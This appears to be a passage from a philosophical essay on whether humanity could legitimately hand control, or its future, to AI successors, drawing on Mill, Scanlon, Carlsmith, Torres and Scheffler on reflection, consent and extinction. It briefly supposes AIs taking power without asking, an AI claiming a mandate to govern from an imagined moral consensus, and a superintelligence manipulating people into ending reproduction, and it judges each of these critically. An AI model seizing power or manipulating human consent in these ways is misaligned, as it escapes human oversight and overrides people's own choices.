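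Bentham's Bulldog argues that people have reason to do what they would want on reflection. If a drink contains poison, for example, you have reason not to drink it, even if you don't know that. This seems right, but it doesn't settle what other people may do to you. In *On Liberty*, Mill says that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only a possibility, the officer should warn him and let him decide. People who favour a handover have time to warn others, and the danger of refusing is uncertain.

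It may also be unclear what people would want on reflection. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, worries that appeals to this are circular and often give no definite answer. Somebody has to decide which conditions are better for reflection. A woman might come to favour AI rule after ten years of reading moral philosophy but oppose it after ten years in local politics, and it isn't obvious which version of her to obey. Carlsmith concludes that people can't simply try to match the self they would become under better conditions, and have to create themselves through their choices.

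People's values might also differ greatly after reflection. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), says that the assumption that human values would converge on reflection is very convenient and that nobody has defended it. He borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area, which share a track for much of the way before one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Most moral theories agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but if a superintelligence pursued one theory as far as it could go, followers of the others might find the result terrible. Some utilitarians want as much bliss as possible, while others care only about preventing suffering and might prefer an empty universe. Carlsmith still expects that many people's ideal futures would be far better than nothing by one another's standards.

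Bentham's Bulldog plans for this kind of disagreement. If there are no moral facts to discover, he wants AIs to act as a parliament in which each theory gets seats in proportion to the share of ideally reflective humans who hold it. In his illustration, 50% of them hold the total view, 20% hold a critical-level view, and 30% think there is no reason to create extra happy people. That may be a fair compromise, but in this example half of humanity would still disagree with the largest party after ideal reflection.

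Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which he quotes with approval, contains a similar fallback. If there is no true ethics that binds everyone, Claude should follow the "basin of consensus" that would emerge if humanity's moral traditions developed in ways that people endorsed. If there is no such consensus either, it should follow the document's own ideals, refined by reflection. These are sensible aims for an AI's character. An AI claiming that it should govern because this imagined consensus favoured it would be much more worrying. Nobody could check the claim without trusting the AI, which would be judging its own case for power.

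T. M. Scanlon's test depends less on guessing what people would say. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Applying the test means comparing the burden a principle puts on the person it burdens most with what each other person would lose without it. Small losses to many people can't be added together to outweigh a large loss to one. In Scanlon's example, a technician called Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and is getting painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes to free him. Scanlon thinks they must do it however many millions are watching, because no single viewer loses much.

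Under Scanlon's test, the treatment of each digital mind matters regardless of how many there are. If human rule would leave even one of them in agony, that mind's complaint would be stronger than any voter's complaint about losing influence, which is another reason to stop the cruelty. Scanlon also thinks people have good reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices. They could therefore reasonably reject a principle that let AIs take over without asking, even if the AIs would govern well. So his hypothetical test seems to require actually asking people, although it also lets others discount a refusal made without good reason.

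### When everyone agrees

Suppose every living person who could understand the question agreed, freely and with full knowledge, to the fourth rung of the ladder, where AI successors replace humankind. Some might agree cheerfully. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner party for people working in AI. One guest recalled the host telling them they were lucky to be the last generation that would have to think about having children biologically, since they could upload their minds instead.

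In *Human Extinction* (2024), the philosopher Émile Torres separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and classifies views about extinction by which of the two is considered bad. Suppose the same catastrophe kills ten billion people in each of two worlds, leaving one billion survivors in the first and none in the second.

| View | Is the second catastrophe worse? | What if everyone freely chose to have no children? |
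|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | No, the same number of people die | Nothing bad has happened |
| Further-loss | Yes, it also ends everything people might have gone on to do | The ending is still a loss, perhaps an enormous one |
| Pro-extinctionist | Its aftermath is better, because nobody is left to suffer | The best way for humanity to end |

On an equivalence view, full consent could settle the matter. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches this conclusion from Scanlon's theory in "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017). She argues that people who will never exist can't reject a principle, so nobody can object on their behalf that they were never born. The end of civilisation in itself also gives no particular person a complaint. The objections to extinction come from its effects on living people, including pain, early death, and the distress of knowing that everything is coming to an end.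 Extinction therefore wrongs no one if nobody bears these harms involuntarily.

An AI government could be set up without everyone's cooperation, but extinction through childlessness would need almost every couple to cooperate. Estimates of the smallest population that could keep the species going range from about 150 people to 40,000. Even at the high end, one person in every 200,000 could keep humanity going if they had children with each other. A vote could not stop them unless somebody also used force or denied them land and food. Ending humankind by agreement would therefore require something close to unanimity, which is out of reach for every other kind of handover.

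The persuasion would have to be honest too. Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone to stop having children. An equivalence theorist would have no objection if its arguments were good. But if it persuaded people through superhuman manipulation, their agreement would be no more valid than consent a surgeon got by lying about the operation.

Further-loss theorists would object even to honest persuasion. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", because it would prevent all the happiness of future generations. Others point to the loss of art and science, or of the only beings known to act for moral reasons. Consent doesn't answer this objection, because people can waive only their own claims, and no one now alive has a claim to the lost happiness or art. Before he died in 1924, Franz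 Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, but Brod published them, including *The Trial*. Kafka had every right to want them burned, and burning them would have wronged nobody, but it would still have been a great loss.

Faggella and Moravec could reply that a handover avoids this loss, because the successors would carry on whatever was valuable. That depends partly on whether the successors had experiences. Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have proposed AI successors as insurance, for use only if something else destroyed humanity, and they allow that the successors might not be conscious. The philosopher Alexandre Erler replied in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) that few people would want many extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if they wrote brilliant books or played superb chess without being aware of it. He doubts that a world of such machines,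 with nobody to notice what they achieved, would have much value. Using successors only as insurance takes nothing from anyone alive. But if people all agreed to die out in favour of unconscious successors, on Erler's view they would have given up nearly everything of value by mistake.

People who are content to leave no descendants may also underestimate how much they need other people to have them. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Most people would be horrified, although their own lives would be no shorter. He also discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for 25 years, so humanity is dying out without anyone dying early. He thinks that in either case people would find much of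 what they do pointless, from cancer research to writing music or keeping up a tradition. If so, a voter who accepts the end of humankind as long as she can live out her own life is giving up part of what makes that life worth living.

The philosopher Susan Wolf, commenting on Scheffler's lectures, was less sure. People who know that humanity will eventually die out still care about their work, so she questioned whether they ought to stop caring if extinction were coming sooner. AI successors might also make extinction easier to accept. A composer might not mind leaving her music to machines that loved it, and a cancer researcher would be delighted if AIs cured the disease first. Scheffler's claim is a guess about psychology, because nobody knows how people would feel in a world where the youngest person was 25.

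If people stopped having children and found it unbearable, they would have some time to change their minds. The last girls born could have children until they were about 45, or later with frozen eggs. Until then, each couple could withdraw its consent without anyone's permission, as long as the successors did not interfere.
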